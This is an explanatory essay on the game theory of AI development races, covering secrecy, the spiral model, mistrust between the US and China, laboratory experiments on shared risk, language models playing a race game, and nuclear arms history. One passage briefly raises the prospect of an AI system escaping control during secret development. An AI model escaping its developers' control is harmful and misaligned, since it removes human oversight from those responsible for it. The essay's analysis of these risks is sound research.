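Secrecy makes pacing harder because it delays the response to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can see a rival's model only when it is deployed, some time after it is developed. A company that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival notices. When the rival starts racing too, the first company keeps that lead, and the higher profits it brings, for as long as both survive.

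With the same numbers and a constant rate of disaster, pacing can be an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough:

| Annual rate of disaster past the safety limit | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Outside evaluators could shorten the delay, which would matter most where the danger is just high enough to make pacing possible. But the model assumes that a system creates no risk until it is deployed. If a system developed in secret could escape control during development, the danger would begin before the rival had seen anything.

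Backward induction can favour restraint when companies see each other's decisions immediately. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race in which stopping is permanent. At some level of technology, the danger becomes high enough that a company would stop if its rival had already stopped. A company that reaches this level knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, so neither goes past it. They may still go further than a company with no competition would, because a company whose rival has advanced has at least as much to gain from advancing itself.

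In both models, no single move can win outright. A lead raises profits but never lets the leader shut out its rival or stop it from responding. In the hidden-progress example, a company that cheated for ten months would gain a lead equal to about five months of full-speed development. If that lead were decisive, the rival would discover the cheating only after losing the power to punish it.

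## How much of a race comes from misreading the rival?

Some races happen because one side wants to dominate the other. Others happen because each side would accept a pause but wrongly believes the other wouldn't. Better knowledge of the rival could correct that mistake and prevent the race, but if the rival does want to dominate, it would only confirm the other side's fears.

These mistakes are easy to make because preparing to defend can look the same as preparing to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. But the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. The British Foreign Secretary,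 Edward Grey, saw the danger to Britain but not the danger to Germany. He wrote that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

A state that builds powerful AI so that nobody can dominate it gives its rivals a similar reason to worry.

### Fear or ambition?

In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two models of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, both sides want security. One takes a hard line because it thinks the other is aggressive, and the other arms out of fear, which seems to prove the first side right. In the deterrence model, one side really is aggressive. Its rival tries to calm it with concessions, but the aggressor sees them as weakness and demands more. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side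 comply. Firmness makes things worse in the spiral model but is the recommended response in the deterrence model.

Jervis traced spirals to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders don't realise that their own weapons frighten others, so they conclude that a rival who objects must be planning an attack. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

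Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and take an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. Partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, the British were inclined to think that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security. Jervis thinks a state that is more alert to the security dilemma is more likely to make this mistake.

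The same events can support either model. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, describe a 2022 defence conference at which the American defence secretary said that his country's policy on Taiwan hadn't changed but China's apparently had. His Chinese counterpart replied that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces were changing the status quo. In AI, if China spent more on its own chips after the United States restricted exports, the spending could reflect fear or ambition.

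Agreement about the danger of AI doesn't settle which model applies, because a frightened state and an ambitious one can both believe that the chance of disaster is 20%. The size of the risk does affect how much a state loses by misreading its rival. In the numerical example, at a 20% risk, if A races against a rival that would have matched its restraint, both sides get −1.80 instead of 0. If A pauses against a rival that races anyway, A gets −2.60 instead of −1.80. A therefore loses 1.80 by starting a needless race and 0.80 by misplacing its trust. At a 12% risk, the losses are 1.08 and 0.88, so mistaking a frightened rival for an ambitious one is worse when the technology is more dangerous.

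### How much doubt can a pause survive?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the spiral model into a formal game, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky restate with two types of player. A security seeker prefers a joint pause to racing alone, while a committed racer always races. Each side knows its own type but not its rival's. Both also know each other's level of mistrust, which is the probability a side assigns to its rival being a committed racer.

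Acemoglu and Wolitzky set the payoff for a joint pause at 1 and for a joint race at 0. If racing alone is worth *g* and pausing alone is worth −*l*, two security seekers can both pause only if neither side's mistrust is above

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

Rescaled this way, the example with a 12% risk has *g* and *l* both equal to about 0.81, which gives a limit of 19%. If either side's doubt about the other is above this limit, both race. For example, if A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is a committed racer, A will race even if B trusts A completely, and B can foresee this and will race too. But a doubt of 1% or 2% does no harm here, because this model has none of the intermediate types through which fear spread in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

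Mistrust does less damage if one side moves first and the other can see what it does. If A races, B will see it and race too, so A can't gain by racing alone. The table shows the highest level of mistrust at which pausing can still be A's best choice.

| Chance of disaster | Both choose at once | B sees A's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 19% | 55% |
| 15% | 37% | 61% |
| 20% | 56% | 69% |

The figures in the last column are for the case where B always sees correctly what A has done. If B had a 10% chance of mistaking A's pause for racing, A's limit at a 12% risk would fall from 55% to 50%.

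Kydd concluded that tragic spirals, in which two security seekers end up in conflict, are probably a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. In the example, whether this holds depends on how risky AI is. Assume both sides choose at once, their mistrust matches the real share of committed racers, and security seekers pause unless their mistrust exceeds the limit. At a 20% risk, they give up on a pause only if more than 56% of rivals are committed racers, so the chance that a race is between two security seekers is less than 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20%. At a 12% risk, they give up once the share of committed racers passes 19%, and up to 66% of races could be between two security seekers. Misplaced fear can therefore explain the largest share of races when AI is only just dangerous enough to make a pause worthwhile.

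Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that tragic conflicts can be much more common when two sides interact repeatedly. If a state knows when its rival has misread a peaceful act as a hostile one, it can keep showing restraint until the rival learns the truth, and two security seekers eventually reach peace. If it doesn't know, it may mistake the rival's response for unprovoked aggression. Two security seekers can then become trapped in permanent conflict, and the chance remains substantial even when misreadings are very rare. AI inspectors could reduce this danger by telling a developer what they have reported to its rivals.

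### Why frightened states look aggressive

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that even perfectly rational states would grow more suspicious when a rival arms, a reaction often attributed to psychological bias. Both aggressive and frightened states arm, so an observer has to judge how frightened the rival is likely to be. This depends on what the rival thinks of the observer, which the observer can't be sure of either.

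Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a committed racer, and then sees A race. If B thinks half of all security seekers in A's position would be frightened enough to race, its estimate should rise to 18%. But if B thinks its own good intentions are so obvious that only one in ten would be that frightened, its estimate should rise to 53%. At a 15% risk of disaster, when both choose at once, B can join a pause only if its estimate is no higher than 37%. B could therefore still join one in the next round with an estimate of 18%, but not with 53%. Acheson's reply was an extreme version of B's second assumption, since he thought an innocent country could have no reason to be afraid.

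Charles Glaser, another political scientist, objected to the idea that states should assume the worst about a rival whose intentions they can't determine. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), he noted that a state with no new information has no reason to change its estimate of the rival, and that assuming the worst can lead to needlessly provocative policies. But he also noted that no amount of information can settle whether a rival will become greedier later, because its current leaders can't commit their successors to their own goals.

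A state can also arm without having made any mistake. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous* (Glaser, 2004) judges a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to protect itself in the situation it faces. If it is, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. A race makes war unnecessarily likely when a state arms although its situation doesn't call for it.

By this test, A is right to race at a 12% risk if it has good evidence that a quarter of rivals like B are committed racers and it can't show its restraint first. B may turn out to be a security seeker, but A's choice would still have been rational. Correcting exaggerated fears wouldn't help here, because A's fear isn't exaggerated and A needs evidence about B in particular.

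### Gestures that an aggressor wouldn't make

Kydd argued that a security seeker can reveal itself by taking a risk that an aggressor would be unwilling to take. He noted that the risk has to be of middling size. An aggressor will also make a concession that has no military importance, so making one doesn't show that a state is a security seeker. If the concession is too dangerous, even a security seeker won't make it.

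Kydd later studied a two-round version of his model, called the reassurance game. Pausing in the first round carries a risk, but it lets a side find out whether its rival will pause too. We can use the numerical example to estimate how large that risk should be. Suppose each round carries a 12% chance of a disaster that both sides survive, and each side sees a 50% chance that the other is a committed racer, one that values winning at 3 instead of 1. If there were only one round and both sides chose at once, this much mistrust would rule out a pause.

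With two rounds, a security seeker is willing to pause in the first if that round's stakes are less than about 1.6 times the second's. A committed racer could also pause, hoping to exploit a trusting rival later, but the racer gains more by racing immediately if the first round's stakes are more than about half the second's. Between these limits, only a security seeker pauses in the first round, so two security seekers can identify each other and pause in both rounds.

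In AI, a public statement of concern doesn't distinguish a developer that would slow down if its rival did from one that would race anyway, because either could easily make it. Giving up all advanced chips would be too dangerous for both. A delay long enough to lose customers but too short to lose the race might work as a signal. The reassurance game assumes that nobody can win decisively in the first round, so such signals should be more useful early in a race than near its end.

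Kydd's 2005 book applied the reassurance game to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took dramatic and often unilateral steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe. An expansionist leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers that Gorbachev was not expansionist.

Kydd's 1997 model implies that weak states, and states that a race or war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back as a signal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the side that is behind has the most reason to race, probably because it would still lose if both sides paused.

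### What the superpowers thought of each other

During the Cold War, researchers commonly treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested this assumption by surveying members of the US Senate and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing official statements from both countries. Plous concluded that the race might be better described as a "perceptual dilemma". Each side most wanted both to disarm, but thought the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

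The AI example becomes a perceptual dilemma if the risk is 20% and both sides value winning at 1, but each thinks the other values it at 3. Each expects the other to race, so both race and get −1.80, although both would have kept a joint pause. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a prisoner's dilemma, but it could end if both sides came to hold accurate beliefs.

Plous's survey is better evidence of how Americans saw the Soviet Union than of whether they misread it. Senators had good reason to say that their country wanted mutual disarmament, whatever they would have done in practice. The people standing in for Soviet leaders could describe the Soviet position, but not what those leaders privately wanted.

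In a second paper with the same main title, Plous (1987) compared matching the other side's moves in an arms race game with cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching. Opening with cooperation worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because unexpected cooperation corrects a false belief in the first game but gives a rival something to exploit in the second.

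### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many American arguments for speed rest on a belief about China's goals. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) summarised the usual story as a desperate race to create a superintelligence that will let the winner dominate the world. If China isn't trying to do this, the United States is racing partly in response to a threat that doesn't exist, as it did with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s.

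The best-known case against the race story comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI. In his Wire China article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasted Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that puts long-term development first. He noted that American commissions and think tanks were calling for a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* warned that the story of a race for a decisive advantage could come true because people believed it.

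China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports his reading, since its main targets are for spreading AI through the economy. Company statements are less reassuring. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Spending is hard to interpret because American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. A modest programme might mean that China doesn't want superintelligence, or that it can't yet pursue it.

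Some people who promote the story of a race benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* described technology companies spreading it through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation, arguing that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of all. Their interest in the story makes the number of people repeating it poor evidence that it is true, though it doesn't make the story false.

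The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the competition comes from a real disagreement about how the world should be organised, rather than from misreading. It also argues that China has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. If so, better communication would clarify the conflict without resolving it.

These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. China could have no crash programme to build AGI and still want a very different world order, or be an unreliable partner in an agreement to pause AGI development. Trade disputes are weak evidence of whether it would keep a pact to prevent a shared catastrophe, because a country that cheats on trade doesn't expose itself to disaster.

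*Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and a survey of nearly 500 about China. Their views varied more than talk of a hawkish consensus in Washington suggests, but many perceived groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter noted instances of professional pressure. If experts sound tougher in public than they are in private, Chinese officials and other Americans who follow the public debate will overestimate American hostility. The survey covered only Americans and China policy in general, so it can't show whether the two governments misjudge each other's aims in AI.

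An older survey experiment suggests that public opinion is hard to change. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested several messages about an AI arms race on American respondents. Most of the messages barely affected their preferences, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

### How much could accurate beliefs remove?

A pause between two governments is possible only if both would keep it, so encouraging evidence about China is not enough to show that one is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the Trump administration strongly emphasized keeping American AI technology dominant worldwide. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether it would give up a lead.

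Suppose each government independently has a 70% chance of being a security seeker. Both are then security seekers 49% of the time, so perfect knowledge of each other's aims would make a joint pause possible in about half of cases. In the other half, it would reveal that at least one side intended to race. The chance that both are security seekers would be 81% if each had a 90% chance, and 25% if each had a 50% chance. The 70% is only a guess, since nobody has measured these chances. But even fairly optimistic guesses about each government leave a large chance that at least one wouldn't keep a pause.

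Accurate beliefs about a rival are more likely to slow the race than to end it. If China is concentrating on spreading AI through its economy, rather than sprinting close behind American developers toward superintelligence, those developers have more time and could spend some of it on safety without losing the lead. But they would still be competing with one another. OpenAI could understand China's plans correctly and still not know whether Anthropic was about to release a stronger model.

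## What do people do in experiments when they know the danger?

People in experiments often fail to prevent a disaster even when they all know how likely it is and how much they would lose. The researcher sets the payoffs and explains them to everyone, so ignorance of the danger can't be why a group fails. Groups do much better when they know exactly where the danger begins and can talk beforehand.

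### Destroying a shared resource

In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups repeatedly draw income from a shared resource that worked like a fishery. The more a group took in total, the more likely it was to destroy the resource and end everyone's income. Every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly.

In one version, a group faced no risk if it kept its total below a limit. Staying below the limit was an equilibrium and would have earned the players nearly the maximum, but they didn't settle there. This version resembles the assurance game, in which restraint is the best choice for anyone who expects it from the others.

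Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and got the same result when players couldn't communicate. They then let five groups talk face to face. Three stayed in the safe zone and two quickly destroyed the resource.

Walker, Blanco and Haller (2017), in *Externalities in appropriation*, found that people generally cooperated more when the possible loss was larger, but those who expected little cooperation from others cooperated less as the loss grew. They may have expected the resource to be lost anyway and decided to take what they could first. Warnings about AI could similarly make a developer more reckless if it already expects little restraint from its rivals.

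### Paying to prevent a likely loss

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people respond to different levels of a known risk. Thirty groups of six students played a game about climate change. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Each group needed to raise €120, half of its members' combined money. If it fell short, its members risked losing everything they had kept, with a probability they were told at the start.

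| Chance of loss | Each keeps if all pay half | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay, because they could expect to keep more money by gambling. At 90%, reaching the target was worth five times as much as paying nothing, and a student who expected the others to pay half their money would do best by doing the same. Even so, half the groups missed the target, most of them narrowly, so their members paid nearly enough to remove the risk but still faced it.

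Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that failed groups could learn to do better if they played again. Developers could learn the same way from small AI accidents, but not from one that nobody survives.

### Unsure how bad, or unsure where it begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of why this matters. A country that cuts emissions bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, which normally makes climate policy a prisoner's dilemma. A known threshold for catastrophe can change this. If countries are together cutting just enough to stay below the threshold, any country that cuts less pushes everyone over it, itself included. Each will then do its share if it expects the others to do theirs. If nobody knows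 where the threshold is, climate policy can become a prisoner's dilemma again.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for €0.10 each and ten more for €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying any, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding individual pledges.

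With a threshold of 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who bought none while the other nine bought their shares would save €6 and lose more than €15. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had paid.

| What the students didn't know | Average chips bought | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
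|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Cooperation collapsed when students were unsure of the threshold, and all 20 groups in the bottom two rows suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Two groups in the top row failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

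The effect of one more chip explains the difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip cost €1 but was worth only €0.20 to the buyer, with €0.15 coming from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return that every chip earned each student. It was worth €2 to the ten students together, so the group gained from each extra chip even though the buyer lost money.

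For a possible range of *R* chips and a loss of *X*, the expensive chips are worth buying only if

*X* / *R* ≥ 0.95,

where 0.95 is the price of a chip minus what it earns its buyer. With a loss of €15, *R* can be no more than 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with five versions of the game, each with 100 students. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. All ten groups failed when the range was 140–160, and all ten failed when it was 135–165. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80% at 145–155 to 55% at 140–160 and 46% at 135–165.

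Maas, Goemans and colleagues (2017) also found in *Dilemmas, coordination and defection* that people were less able to coordinate and more likely to destroy a shared resource when the tipping point was uncertain. Taxes and fines prevented the destruction.

AI development resembles the game with an unknown threshold. Developers may agree that losing control of a system would be terrible, but nobody knows how capable a system has to be before that happens. Suppose a developer gains 0.5 from each step it takes beyond its rivals and loses 9 if it crosses the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, the first step has an expected loss of 0.9, so the developer stops. If it is equally likely to be at any of the next 30, the expected loss is only 0.3, so the developer continues. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, because fewer possible places for the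 threshold remain. But a developer that looks only one step ahead would still take up to 12 steps, with a 40% chance overall of crossing the threshold.

Better tests of AI systems would narrow the range, but the 2014 results suggest that narrowing it a little may not change what anyone does.

The formula gives a more hopeful result for very large losses. If each student had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, an extra chip would have been worth its price to the buyer even with a range of 100 chips, though neither experiment tested a loss that large. A developer that counts the full loss from extinction might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty, but one that counts only its own bankruptcy has less to lose and is closer to the students' position.

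### When talking helps

The economist David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992 and reported in 1995 that letting people talk raised cooperation in social dilemmas by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, which was much larger for face-to-face talk than for written messages. Simple theory predicts no effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by breaking a promise whatever the other does.

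Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner compared talk with punishment in 1992. Groups of eight shared a resource that they could overuse but not destroy. In one set of games, groups that couldn't communicate earned about 21% of the maximum possible, while groups that talked between rounds earned about 73%. Groups that could fine one another but not talk earned 37%, but only 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best. They earned 93%, and kept 90% after paying for enforcement because they rarely had to fine anyone.

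Fines let people punish a cheat while still cooperating themselves. Irwin recommended this kind of punishment in a review for the World Bank, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*. Such fines are hard to arrange between AI developers without an outside authority. A developer can also punish a rival that races by racing too, but this adds to the danger for everyone.

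Talk serves a different purpose in an assurance game, where people only need to be confident in one another to cooperate. Russell Cooper and colleagues tested this in 1992. Players could choose a safe option worth 800 points whatever their partner did, or a risky one worth 1,000 points if their partner chose it too and nothing otherwise. The risky option was worth choosing only for a player at least 80% confident that their partner would choose it too. That is close to the 81% confidence each side needs in the AI example when the chance of disaster is 12%. Without messages, pairs almost never both took the risk. When one player could announce a plan, about half of pairs did, and when both could, about nine in ten did.

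That success may make the AI case look more hopeful than it is. In the experiment, a player who chose the safe option got 800 points either way and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, so Aumann's objection to cheap talk did not apply, as it does in the AI example.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, whether students kept their pledges depended heavily on their incentives. Students pledged in the same way in every version, yet 98% kept their pledges when the threshold was known and only 18% did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the questionnaire for the 2014 experiment, students facing narrow ranges mostly said their pledges signalled what they meant to do, while those facing wider ranges mainly used pledges to encourage others to contribute.

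A shared danger can also help people communicate. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning disasters into success* (2016) describes an experiment by Therese Lindahl, Anne-Sophie Crépin and Caroline Schill in which groups managed a resource that might suddenly start growing more slowly. The threat seemed to make the groups communicate more effectively, which helped them commit to cooperating and share what they knew.

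### One rival or fifteen

Groups find it harder to coordinate when the least cooperative member decides the result for everyone. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in 1990 with seven groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a student who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

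All seven levels were equilibria, and everyone preferred the highest. Within ten rounds, most students were choosing 1, and the lowest choice in every group was 1. But when two students played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

A large group can easily fail to coordinate even if its members are trustworthy. Someone who thinks each of 14 others is 90% likely to choose 7 should put the chance that they all will at only 23%. If any one of four rivals could spoil a pause by racing, an AI developer would need to think each was about 95% likely to pause to be 81% confident that they all would.

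Small groups can still fail to coordinate. Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997) noted that in experiments, even groups of only eight users overused shared resources or ran a high risk of destroying them. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten usually succeeded when they could exchange pledges and knew the threshold. The handful of companies at the frontier of AI is therefore small enough to coordinate, but only if they can communicate. Coordination is also easier if restraint remains worthwhile for the others when one company holds out.

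### Shared and private information

In 2014, Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested how common knowledge affects cooperation. People recruited online played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a sure profit or try to work together for a larger one, which they earned only if both chose it. Some players learned of the opportunity privately. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. A last group heard that the news had gone out over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge.

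Players were least willing to try working together when they had private knowledge and most willing when they had common knowledge. With one or two extra layers of knowledge, they were somewhere in between. They therefore treated a public announcement as special, as theory predicts. But many also took the risk with only one or two extra layers, which the strict logic of Rubinstein's email game would rule out, so people don't seem to follow that reasoning to the end.

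An experiment published in 2004 by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels found a smaller difference. Groups of 15 chose between a safe option and one that paid only if enough others chose it. Either everyone saw the same accurate number for how good conditions were, or each player saw a slightly different private estimate. In both cases, players settled on a cutoff and took the risk only when conditions were better than that. Seeing the same number made them somewhat more willing to take the risk.

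The two results are consistent because the butcher with private knowledge couldn't tell whether the baker had heard anything, whereas Heinemann's players knew that everyone had a good estimate. An announcement should help most when people doubt that others have heard the news. The heads of the leading AI companies have all publicly warned of the danger, so another warning would probably do less to help them coordinate than evidence about what each will do.

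### People playing an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with people recruited online, 340 of whom finished. Players were paired, and each ran a company. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned it more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

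The winner then risked losing all its earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see their own risk and their rival's throughout.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Domingos and Han had set out to compare the 60% and 90% versions, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% version later.

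At the highest risk, these choices greatly reduced the players' expected combined earnings. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 points, while two who never did would each expect about 7. But if one player always chose safe development, the other could win the whole prize with a single unsafe round, which would carry only a 10% risk and be worth about 99 points on average. The players had a strong incentive to get slightly ahead, so their choices don't show that they were ignoring the danger.

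The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the risk did. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would choose it were more than twice as high. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices. We would expect this pattern from the spiral model, in which cautious people speed up because their rivals do. However, the analysis was exploratory, and because each choice depended on everything that had happened before, it can't show how much one move caused the next.

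The setback hurt only the winner, so a player who took risks and lost the race faced no penalty, and a careful player never suffered for a rival's carelessness. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how competition tempts people to take risks than of how they treat a shared threat.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same race against copies of themselves. The table compares the models' first five rounds with the human players'.

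| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently the players behaved. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but hardly reacted to its rival's last move, even though a rival's last move best predicted what people did. People also differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

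A single instruction could outweigh everything else. Telling a model that it was running a company whose head had a strong rather than a weak appetite for risk raised its rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Some models may also have lost track of the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

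*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 written scenarios, many about governments and companies facing AI risks. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. In one scenario, a defence minister had to choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast advised deploying quickly.

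GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of stag hunts. The stag hunt results are more surprising, because a player in that game who expects others to cooperate has no reason not to cooperate. A government that relied on such a model for advice might reject a pause it would have been happy to keep. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%.

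### From students to companies and states

Experiments with small stakes can still be informative, because the outcome of most of these games depends on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it, and a researcher can set that ratio with a few euros. But the ratio for AI is disputed, and no experiment has offered students anything like control of the future. In the 2012 experiment, students' attitudes to risk had no visible effect on their choices, which gives some reason to think that a game's structure matters more than its players' temperament.

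Cooperation is easier when the players are equal. In the game with a threshold of 150 chips, ten students in identical positions could all see that a fair share was 15, and 56% of players bought exactly that number. AI companies differ in size, speed and wealth, so they have no equally obvious fair share. An agreement that set the same limit for each company, for example, would suit the leader better than a company trying to catch up.

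Students also play for themselves, whereas chief executives and presidents answer to others. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three and had them play three climate games of ten rounds each. In the published version of this research, some countries elected a representative to decide for them and could vote that person out after each game. They tended to elect selfish representatives, who paid less than their share. Fairer players paid extra and made up almost all of the shortfall. This works when a group only needs to reach a total, because one member can pay what another withholds. A careful AI developer can't make up for a reckless one this way if the reckless one's system is enough to cause the disaster.

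## Why did the nuclear powers keep arming when both knew what war would do?

The United States and the Soviet Union both feared nuclear war, but many of their leaders thought that building more weapons made war less likely. A bomb in storage did little harm to its owner, so each side could fear the weapons' use and still see good reasons to build them. The world's total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*).

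| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | About 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | About 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | About 8,300 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | More than 40,000 |
| 2026 | About 3,700 | About 4,400 |

The American figures up to 1986 come from declassified records, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The 2026 figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States built fastest when it was already far ahead and began cutting after 1967, while the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for almost 20 more years. This pattern doesn't fit a simple account of each side matching the other.

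### The plan to prevent a race

In early 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal led a committee on how to control atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own reactors and uranium mines, inspectors would have to judge what each owner meant to do with the product. The consultants proposed that an international authority own every mine and every dangerous plant. Any other mine would then be a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose.

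The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. This was meant to solve the commitment problem by limiting how far power could shift.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, called it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that Baruch had changed the proposal. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All bombs would be eliminated within three months, the veto would stay, and compliance checks would come afterwards.

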